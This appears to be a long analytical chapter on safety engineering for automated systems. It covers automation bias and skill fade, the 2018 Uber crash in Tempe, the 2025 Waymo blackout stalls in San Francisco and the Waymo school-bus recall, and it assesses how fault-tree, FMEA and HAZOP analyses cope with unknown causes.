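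The drivers did well by that measure, but many of them quickly learned the timing of the reminders, as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, reports in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Its president, David Harkey, said that drivers will learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" if that is what the system trains them to think. The three-second response would give a safety case good evidence that drivers nudge the wheel, but very little evidence about whether they would see a lorry stopped ahead.

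More accurate information about the machine can help its users. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

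The physicians received both kinds of information together, so the trial cannot show which kind helped. The ratings were averages from three other language models from different families. This check is also vulnerable to shared errors, because if all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician will see a green light next to a wrong diagnosis.

### Skills that fade

People who supervise an AI component may lose the skill to do its task themselves, even if they understand the component perfectly. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma,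 a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Zhou cautions that the study was observational, that the two groups of patients differed, and that it did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can affect how much they find. However, the later group included more men, who had adenomas more often, and this should have made the decline smaller. The decline also remained after statistical adjustment. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over an average of 28 years, so the doctors may have kept their ability but changed their habits. Zhou mentions another study in which doctors moved their eyes over the screen less when such software was on.

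A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no such decline in detection without software. Researchers followed one centre for three years, with detection software in half of its examination units. They matched 4,712 patients so that the groups with and without the software were similar. Detection without the software improved among doctors who started with high detection rates. This study was also observational, and its results may reflect the habits of one centre.

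Randomised experiments give firmer evidence about cause, though for less specialised tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. Participants got better results while they had AI help, but once it was removed they did significantly worse and were more likely to give up. These trials make the Polish result more believable, but they can't be used to estimate how fast the skills of surgeons or pilots decline. If a safety case relies on a test of the supervisor's skill from before the AI was introduced, that test may be out of date a few months later.

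### Questions that suggest an answer

Some driverless cars can send questions to a remote assistant, a person in a control centre. In Austin, one such assistant gave a wrong answer. How a machine presents a question may affect what the person checks.

*How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer*, from the news service AlphaGalileo, describes two experiments by researchers at North Carolina State University. In the first, 24 people each went on six drives in a simulator. The researchers wanted to know whether prompts kept drivers engaged and better able to take over. Each prompt consisted of a sound and a written question about the surroundings, such as "Is the speed limit still 55 miles per hour?"

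To answer properly, the driver has to look at the road. But the answer is also suggested in the question, so a driver who has missed a new sign could agree without looking. "What is the speed limit?" would be harder to answer that way. The danger is greater when the question assumes that the machine's mistake is correct. If a car has classified a crouching child as a parked scooter, a busy assistant who is asked whether there is room to pass the scooter may judge the gap and never question the label. The simulator experiment tested engagement, so it gives no error rate for misleading questions. To get one, an engineer would have to try different wordings on scenes that the machine has misread.

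### The crash in Tempe

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how several of these problems can combine. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system still in development. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the vehicle's data and a camera facing the operator.

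| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar detects the woman; the system does not place her on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | The system predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | It again predicts no movement |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | It expects her to travel along the next lane |
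| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | The prediction changes with the classification |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | It predicts no movement |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | It expects her to travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | She is partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Steering around her is no longer possible; a one-second delay in braking begins |
| About 1 | Bicycle | The operator looks up |
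| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; the system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator starts to steer; the car is travelling at 39 mph |

The system reported no faults. Each time it changed the woman's classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In ISO 21448 terms, both were functional insufficiencies, and a person walking a bicycle across the road was a triggering condition.

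The delay in braking was deliberate. Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the system waited one second whenever it calculated that it needed to brake harder than a set limit. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking up to the limit could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the system would only slow the car gradually. The design therefore depended most on the operator when the software recognised a danger too late.

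The operator was not watching the road. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

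About five months before the crash, Uber started using one operator per car instead of two, which let it run more test vehicles. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Its reviews between April 2017 and February 2018 found 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones, so managers had reason to know that attention was a problem.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and added a camera system that sent an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's braking active, removed the one-second delay and changed the software to retain an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it.

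### Safeguard or someone to blame

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It said that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to it. People who disagree about human oversight can interpret this finding in opposite ways.

Those who see oversight as a real safeguard can point to the two to four seconds. An attentive person could have braked because something was crossing the road, without having to decide whether it was a vehicle or a bicycle. People and software often fail for different reasons, so a person is valuable as a backup even if she is less reliable than the machine. The trial with reliability cues suggests that supervision can also be improved. The operator in Tempe chose to stream a television show when her job was to watch the road, despite a company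 rule against phone use. If supervisors bore no responsibility for such choices, they would have less reason to watch.

The same report contains evidence for the opposing case, since it says that research consistently finds humans "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. A company that gives someone this task, takes away her colleague and designs the car to delay braking without telling her should expect her to fail sometimes. If attention then focuses on her failure, the company is under less pressure to change the design. Engineers can easily write "the operator will intervene" in a hazard log beside any weakness they have not managed to fix. *Automated driving and safety* (Burton, 2021) describes complacency as a possible result of giving people a mentally unstimulating task, using a framework that also looks for causes in management and regulation.

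In its Tempe investigation, the NTSB looked beyond the operator. It does not assign blame, and it addressed all six of its recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona, the federal road safety agency and an association of state vehicle administrators. But the case against relying on operators is persuasive where a developer has no evidence that operators can do what the design requires. A developer could collect such evidence by measuring how many of the machine's real errors operators catch on ordinary shifts, with only the warning time the design gives them. Uber already had cameras that could have shown how often its operators were watching the road.

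## Organisations, fleets and infrastructure

Uber's switch from two operators to one removed a second observer from the car that crashed in Tempe, but an analyst who examined only the car and its operator would have missed that decision. Software updates, purchasing contracts, gaps between regulations and a fire in an electrical substation can also raise risk from outside the system being analysed.

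### Decisions made far from the machine

A software update can put one mistake into thousands of machines on the same day. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, mention a badly formatted update to a popular security program that stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and financial markets. Retraining can also undo behaviour that used to be safe, so McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021), in *Safer Complex Systems*, want developers to guarantee that behaviour that has passed its checks stays safe when the model changes.

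Commercial pressure can weaken safety checks. According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities when it added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX 8. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful record in a military tanker was enough evidence. But the subsystem differed in important ways on the new aircraft, and Boeing did not tell the pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

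Procurement can leave it unclear who is responsible for preventing which harm. Suppose a hospital buys a model that flags urgent scans, and the contract guarantees a certain accuracy but does not require the supplier to tell the hospital when it retrains the model. The supplier could then retrain the model without either side breaching the contract, and radiologists, unaware of the change, might keep checking for the old model's mistakes.

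Regulators can also leave a gap between two sensible sets of rules. *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving* (Burton, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) examined rules for automated lane-keeping then under consultation in Britain. On British smart motorways, a red X above a lane means that drivers must leave it. The lane-keeping rules did not mention these signs or require a car to be able to change lanes, so a car could have met all of them and still driven on in a closed lane.

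### The Safer Complex Systems framework

McDermid and colleagues' Safer Complex Systems framework sorts causes like these into three layers. Governance covers the laws, standards and incentives through which a society sets the level of risk it accepts. Management covers the coordination of design, operation and maintenance, often across several companies. The task and technical layer covers the technology and the work of the people who use it. It also includes people who never chose to take part, such as the woman crossing the road in Tempe.

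In each layer, causes of complexity have consequences that can lead to systemic failures. The causes include rapid technological change and supply chains with no single owner. The consequences include regulations that lag behind the technology and risks that pass unnoticed from one group to another. A systemic failure is a failure of the whole system caused by how its parts interact. McDermid and colleagues include the 737 MAX accidents, in which the unsafe behaviour came from the aircraft and its pilots together, but would exclude a tyre that bursts on landing because a badly made brake has seized.

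The path resembles the chain from fault to error to failure, but can start without a fault. In an E. coli outbreak in Germany, infected beansprouts entered the food supply although they had undergone all the required tests. McDermid and colleagues trace this to outdated regulations, which led to inadequate regulatory control.

Engineers and managers can interrupt the path during design, for example by having outsiders assess the system, or in operation, for example by rehearsing emergencies. Other conditions make this harder, such as the lack of any authority to coordinate the response. Burton and colleagues applied the framework to the Tempe crash:

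| Layer | What made the system hard to manage | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Fast-changing technology; a state that wanted to attract business and also had to regulate it | Arizona lost regulatory control, and unsuitable vehicles went onto public roads |
| Management | New kinds of safety problem; market pressure; responsibility passed to a poorly trained and supervised operator | Operating procedures did not allow for some kinds of risk |
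| Task and technical | A street more complex than the developers assumed; a system whose safety depended on the operator's attention | The driving software failed, and so did its main backup, the operator |

Burton and colleagues already knew the outcome when they filled in these boxes. The framework offers no way to calculate how much market pressure raised the risk, or to tell which of its many causes will matter next. McDermid and colleagues say that it shows only the broadest links between its elements and would need more explicit ones to be usable for analysis. For now it works better as a set of prompts for analysts to question where they have drawn the system's boundary.

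### What emergence means

The choice of boundary matters because some properties appear only when the parts are together. Researchers call such properties emergent but disagree about the definition. McDermid and colleagues call a behaviour emergent if it comes from interactions between the parts and nobody could predict it from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. Kroll and colleagues call a property emergent if it is simple to describe for the whole system but needlessly complicated to describe part by part.

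A traffic jam, for instance, can travel backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. The jam is emergent under Kroll and colleagues' definition, because one sentence about it replaces a long list of who braked when. Under the stricter definition, it is emergent only if someone who knew exactly how drivers brake and follow each other could not have predicted it.

Taken literally, the stricter definition means that no analysis on paper can identify emergent hazards, although McDermid and colleagues think a simulation with pilots might have revealed the problem with the 737 MAX. For safety work, it is more useful to call a property emergent if it arises from how the system's parts interact and no part has it alone. Such a property may be easy or hard to predict.

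Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a police force that uses a model to predict where crimes will happen, in a city where officers already patrol some neighbourhoods too heavily. Officers make more arrests in those neighbourhoods, and the arrest records become training data for the next model. Discrimination can result even if the model has passed a bias test, and an engineer who examined only the model would not see why.

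### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, as Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. But a car would sometimes first send a request to remote staff, who had to confirm that it was safe to proceed.

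This caused few problems early in the blackout. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, later told the city's supervisors that the difficulties arose as the outage continued into the evening. The cars met more and more dark junctions, and their requests overloaded the staff. Some cars stopped in the middle of junctions with hazard lights blinking, and other drivers had to swerve around them. One resident counted five at the junction outside his home.

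The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That may be the number of stops rather than cars, because Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* puts Waymo's fleet in the city at 800 to 1,000. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car by hand.

At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports, and in one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold. Waymo suspended the service that evening, directed its cars to pull over, brought them back to their depots in waves and reopened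 on Sunday afternoon.

### How the queue grew

Some invented numbers show how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose Waymo's staff can clear 40 requests a minute, and 60 arrive. The queue grows by 20 a minute, and after half an hour:

Requests waiting = (60 − 40) × 30 = 600

Wait for a new request = 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes

A car that sends a request at that point may wait at the junction for 15 minutes. If demand then drops to 20 requests a minute, the staff need another 30 minutes to clear the queue.

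This is not visible on an ordinary day. Call centres plan their staffing with the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that a caller has to wait, based on the number of staff, N, and the load, A. The load is the average number of staff that the calls would keep busy. Suppose 40 staff each take an average of one minute per request. At 20 requests a minute, A is 20, and about 1 request in 18,000 has to wait. At 60 a minute, A is 60, which is more than N. The formula then no longer applies, and the queue grows for as long as the demand lasts.

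Every car follows the same rule on both days. The long wait is emergent in the more useful sense, because it is a property of the cars and staff together, but two lines of arithmetic can predict it. The example may understate the problem because it keeps demand constant. On the street, stalled cars are obstacles that might cause other cars to send their own requests.

By the same arithmetic, Waymo could keep up with 60 requests a minute if it had 50% more staff or if its cars sent a third fewer requests. It has moved towards the second option. Three days after the blackout, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo promised to give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This shortens the queue but removes some human checks. To know whether the change is safe, Waymo needs to know how often those checks caught mistakes.

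### Waymo's account and its critics

Waymo blamed the scale of the outage. It said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed the replies. According to the company, it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It said it was now adapting them to its current scale.

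The 7,000 crossings show that the cars could often manage a dark junction by themselves. But if the city's figure counts separate stops, there was about one stall for every five crossings. This ratio is imprecise because the two counts come from different organisations and some stalled cars may have crossed later.

Waymo has released little that would allow a better estimate. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company conceded at a state utilities commission hearing in January 2026 that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", but did not say how many cars had stalled. In March it declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or what its ratio of remote staff to cars was. Waymo's *Advice, not control* reports that on 17 February it had about 70 remote assistants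 on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The ratio may have been different on the night of the blackout.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and he thought the company should have suspended the service as soon as trouble began. He pointed out that thousands of robotaxis could block the roads in an earthquake.

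In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith calls the conditions unusual "but still foreseeable". He speculates that poor handling of the queue made the delays worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free certain cars before the rest could move, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car separately. If the outage had also brought down the wireless networks, the cars might have had no help.

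Smith also questions what counts as a safe stop. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip, and he wants the industry's standard to set a minimum for it. Stopping to wait for an answer can be the hazard when the analyst's system boundary includes a thousand cars and the city's ambulances, even if it looks cautious when the boundary includes only one car.

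The people who bore this risk had little control over it. California's utilities commission oversees the deployment of robotaxis, while San Francisco's firefighters and police have to get past the stalled ones. Smith argues that first responders in such cities are in effect subsidising the industry. In the framework's terms, risk passed from the company to the public at the management layer, and the city had few means of refusing it at the governance layer.

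KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that Waymo said at the March hearing that it forecasts demand for remote assistance and can increase the supply. The supervisors were rightly sceptical, since a forecast based on ordinary days would miss a surge like the one in December, and extra staff have to be available within minutes. Senator Markey's office, which asked seven companies about their remote staff in February, describes these workers' role as important and little understood.

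### Risks that people already knew about

Kroll and colleagues examined past disasters and found that people knew the risks beforehand but did not act on them, for social, political and economic reasons. They call it a misconception that disasters are freak accidents produced by unforeseeable interactions, and they think ignorance of causes is the wrong thing to worry about. If this is generally true of disasters, better causal models will prevent few accidents, because organisations already fail to use what they know.

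In several cases, an organisation had evidence of a danger before the failure. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in temperatures below those the rockets were designed for, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could do serious damage. The risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. Uber already knew that some operators used their phones before one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

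The suggested remedies therefore concern power more than knowledge. Critics inside a company need protection from retaliation and real influence over decisions. Managers should also commit in advance to limits. Large internet companies, for example, agree on how much downtime they will tolerate and delay new features once a service exceeds it. They can override the limit, but they deliberately make doing so difficult.

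Other cases in the same paper, however, involve unforeseen risks. Developers of an American healthcare model used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. Kroll and colleagues use Chernobyl as an example both of hazards ignored under pressure and of unforeseen interactions between parts that worked as intended. They also write that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that foreseen risks are routinely ignored.

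Their choice of evidence is also a problem, because they picked disasters to illustrate their lessons, and after a disaster investigators can usually find someone who warned of it. To judge how useful a warning was, we would also need to count similar warnings that no disaster followed. A risk that a few engineers know about may still be unknown to the person who makes the decision.

The blackout at first seems to support Kroll and colleagues. Before the state approved commercial robotaxi services in August 2023, the city's transport and fire officials had flagged dozens of reports of cars stopping and blocking traffic. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) had shown how to staff a remote support centre so that bursts of requests rarely exceed its capacity, though in its model each burst came from a single car.

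Goodall (2024) estimated in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States if cars needed help only occasionally. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, so those operators could not serve even that one city if every car needed a driver at once. Goodall was writing about emergency lockdowns, but the shortage would be similar in a power cut. In late 2024 a federal advisory committee recommended emergency plans, and Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley called for planning that accounted for remote assistants being overwhelmed.

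So the hazard was known, at least outside Waymo, but the size of the surge may not have been. It depended on how often a car would send a request at a dark junction in heavy, confused traffic, and Waymo could not have learned much about the consequences from the smaller outages. In the invented queue, hardly anyone waits while demand is at half of capacity, so one would expect the staff to handle a string of small outages successfully until one overwhelms them.

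Waymo could have limited the harm without predicting the surge in requests. It could have decided in advance to stop taking passengers and send cars to the kerb whenever the wait for an answer passed, say, two minutes. Such a rule works whether the surge comes from a blackout, an earthquake or a faulty update. Kroll and colleagues are therefore largely right about the blackout, because the available knowledge already justified such a rule and Waymo had not adopted one.

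Later events in San Francisco are harder to fit into this account. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. On 18 November, several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm, and Waymo paused its service again, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). By then everyone involved knew that many robotaxis could stop at once, but a limit on waiting times might still not have caught a fleet with flat batteries. To choose a limit that would, someone had to work out that cars stuck in a jam keep using power and cannot reach a charger.

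## What missing causal knowledge does to hazard analysis

Hazard analysis should identify possibilities like flat batteries in a traffic jam before they happen. An analyst who doesn't know how part of a system behaves can still complete the analysis, because every method has a form that can be filled in with guesses. The damage can be seen in the case of Waymo's driverless taxis, which from September 2025 onwards repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children, even after Waymo had found a cause and fixed it.

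### The school bus incidents

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. In Texas, drivers approaching the bus must stop and stay stopped while these signals are active.

The first incident to draw the authorities' attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. A Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front, past the stop arm, while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report. Waymo replied that it had already made improvements and would add more in its next software release (Insurance Journal, 2025). Waymo's explanation at the time was that the car could not see the lights or the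 stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*.

Austin's school district then reported 19 such incidents. In a letter reported by Michigan Public (2025), the district said one car drove past "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle", while the student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would do so, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

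Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Its account of the defect is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software had for some time included a feature to keep the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release of 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. As a result, while a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on to clear the way.

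Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October, while investigating why such incidents had become more common. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and all affected cars had it by 17 November. The new software prioritised staying still for a school bus over keeping out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the defect, all from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions.

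The district had complained that five of its 19 incidents came after Waymo reassured it about the software in a letter of 5 November. The cars in those five incidents may still have been waiting for the correction, but the car in an incident on 1 December must already have received it. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas* includes the district's description of a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute before a Waymo car passed it.

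### A wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

The best documented incident happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. A school bus had stopped in a westbound lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus.

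The Waymo car's software sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed the bus. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, followed by a car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

Two days later, a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. The district had documented 23 incidents by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026).

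In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into the recall itself. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that the agency found most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. NHTSA will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

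Waymo replied that its cars now behave much better around school buses and that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The article also notes that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

Neither statement establishes whether the fix worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while the period afterwards includes most of a school year. If, to use invented numbers, the cars had passed 10 buses in the two months before the fix and 15 in eight months of term after it, most of the incidents would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to about 2. Waymo's statement is also inconclusive, because a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, as in the first event listed in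 the recall report, and schools were on holiday for part of the time since March. Comparing the two periods properly would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met in each.

By early December 2026, neither agency had published findings on the causes. Nobody has explained publicly why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have had a poor picture, been asked a confusing question or been rushed. The four cars that had driven past may also have made the signals look inactive. It is also unclear whether the later incidents came from the defect described in the recall, from wrong answers by assistants or from something else. Waymo has been testing its cars with the district's buses to learn more about their stop arms' lighting patterns, which suggests that it has not ruled out a problem with detecting the signals.

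Even the explanation in the recall report is incomplete. The form's separate field for the cause of the defect is blank. Waymo describes what the software miscalculated but does not explain what in the new prediction method led to the mistake, or how much of that method the company had fitted to data.

### A fault tree for the bus

An engineer analysing this hazard in the summer of 2025 could have started with a fault tree. The engineer supplies the causes, the gates and a probability for each basic event, and the analysis gives the minimal cut sets and the overall probability of the hazard.

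The top event here is that a car passes a school bus with active signals. With what is now public, the tree needs at least three branches under an OR gate. The software may fail to recognise the signals. It may recognise them, stop the car and then move it on to clear the way. Or it may stop the car and send a question that an assistant answers wrongly. For small probabilities:

P(pass) ≈ P(miss) + P(clear the way) + P(ask) × P(wrong answer, given ask)

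Most analysts would think of the first branch but would probably miss the second, because no part of the car has to fail for it to happen. The feature that clears the way worked as intended for ambulances and city buses, and before the August release it had not caused this behaviour around school buses. An analyst who drew a correct tree in July would have had to redraw it in August, but a change in how the software predicts other road users is not an obvious reason to reopen an analysis of school buses.

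In the third branch, asking a remote assistant a question adds a way for the hazard to arise when the car is already waiting. On 12 January the car had stopped and would have complied with the law by staying where it was, but the assistant's answer released it. An analyst could easily draw this branch wrongly by treating the assistant as a backup and joining the assistant's error to the software's with an AND gate, as with the two pumps. That gate would mean that the car passes the bus only if both the software and the assistant miss the signals.

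The last term of the formula requires the assistant's error rate on the scenes that lead the software to ask it a question. A test on ordinary pictures of buses would not measure that rate. If low sun hides the bus's red lights from the car's cameras, and the assistant receives only those cameras' images, the glare can make the software ask and also make the assistant answer wrongly. Traffic that ignores the bus could do the same.

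Engineers have no obvious source for the probability of the second branch. They could count how often cars wait correctly. If they see no failures in n encounters, they can use a standard rule of thumb to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. A fleet that met 300 stopped buses a day (an invented figure) would take 100 school days to collect them. Waymo began replacing the August release less than two months after most of the fleet received it. Engineers would therefore have to combine counts from several releases and assume that the releases behave alike around school buses, but Waymo's releases behaved differently.

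### Part by part

Failure modes and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts from the parts of the system rather than from a bad outcome. Engineers list the parts and ask how each could fail and what would follow. In a common version, they also score each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect in time, then multiply the three scores to rank the failures by which to deal with first.

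A few rows for the school bus might look like this:

| Part | How it fails | Effect on the car | Difficult entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Gives no picture | Cannot detect the signals | None; engineers can measure how often cameras fail |
| Signal detector | Misses the red lights | May not stop | How often, because this depends on the bus, the light and the angle |
| Prediction software | Wrongly predicts that the bus needs the car's space | Moves off too early | This kind of failure, which nobody had seen before September 2025 |
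| Feature that clears the way | It doesn't fail | Moves off too early | The whole row |
| Remote assistant | Answers "No" when the signals are active | Moves off too early | How often, and why |

The row for the feature that clears the way is the most likely to be missing, because FMEA starts from failures of parts and this part worked as designed. An engineer could add a row for the feature being active at the wrong time, but would first have to foresee that the two rules could conflict at a school bus.

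The scores can also depend on a guess. Suppose a team rates a wrong answer by the assistant 10 for severity and 5 for difficulty of detection, but has no data to choose between 1 and 4 for how often it occurs. The product is 50 with a 1 and 200 with a 4, so a company that acts on everything above 100 would ignore the wrong answer in the first case and redesign the system in the second.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, traces this difficulty to the method's origins in hardware. Engineers know what a hardware part should do and have measured how long such parts typically last, so they can treat its failures as random events with a known rate. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. An occurrence score for the August defect would have had to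 depend on how often a car met the conditions that triggered it, and nobody yet knew those conditions.

### Guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which engineers developed for chemical plants, relies less on part failures. A team of specialists divides the system into elements, called nodes, and combines an attribute of each node, such as the flow in a pipe, with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "early" and "other than". "No flow" or "more flow" is a deviation from what the designers intended. The team looks for each deviation's causes, its consequences and ways to deal with it, and records all of these in a table.

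For the school bus, one node could be the car's wait, with its departure as an attribute. The guide word "early" then gives "the car departs early", which describes the incidents in Atlanta and Austin well. Another node could be the assistant's reply, for which "other than" gives a reply that doesn't match the scene. A competent team could have written down both deviations before any car had passed a bus.

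The causes column is harder to fill in. Under "departs early", the team would probably list that the detector loses sight of the lights, or that the software wrongly concludes that the arm has gone back in. A good chairman might ask what else could make a waiting car move. Someone who knew about the priority-vehicle feature and remembered that its designers had included school buses could then have identified the conflict. Of the three methods, HAZOP had the best chance of finding the conflict.

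But the team would still have needed to decide what to do about it. If they had tested for the conflict before the August release, the cars would probably have waited as they should, since Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with that release. The team could reasonably have recorded the conflict as theoretical and closed the entry. To keep it open, they would have had to know that the good result depended on the prediction method and that Waymo was about to change that method.

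HAZOP also looks for deviations from the design's intention, and here the design had two intentions that conflicted. A car that stays put deviates from the intention to clear the way for priority vehicles, and a car that moves deviates from the intention to wait for children. The team can use the guide words to find either deviation, but not to decide which intention should come first.

### Hindsight

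All of this is much easier to write with the recall report. The branch for clearing the way is in the fault tree because Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October 2025, after cars had begun to pass buses. Waymo may also have considered some of these entries in its own analyses, which could have failed for reasons that aren't public. A fairer test of the methods would be to give the design documents from before August 2025 to analysts who had never heard of the incidents, and count how many analysts listed the conflict. The test should also count the other hazards they listed, because a team that writes down 500 possibilities may include the right one and still not act on it.

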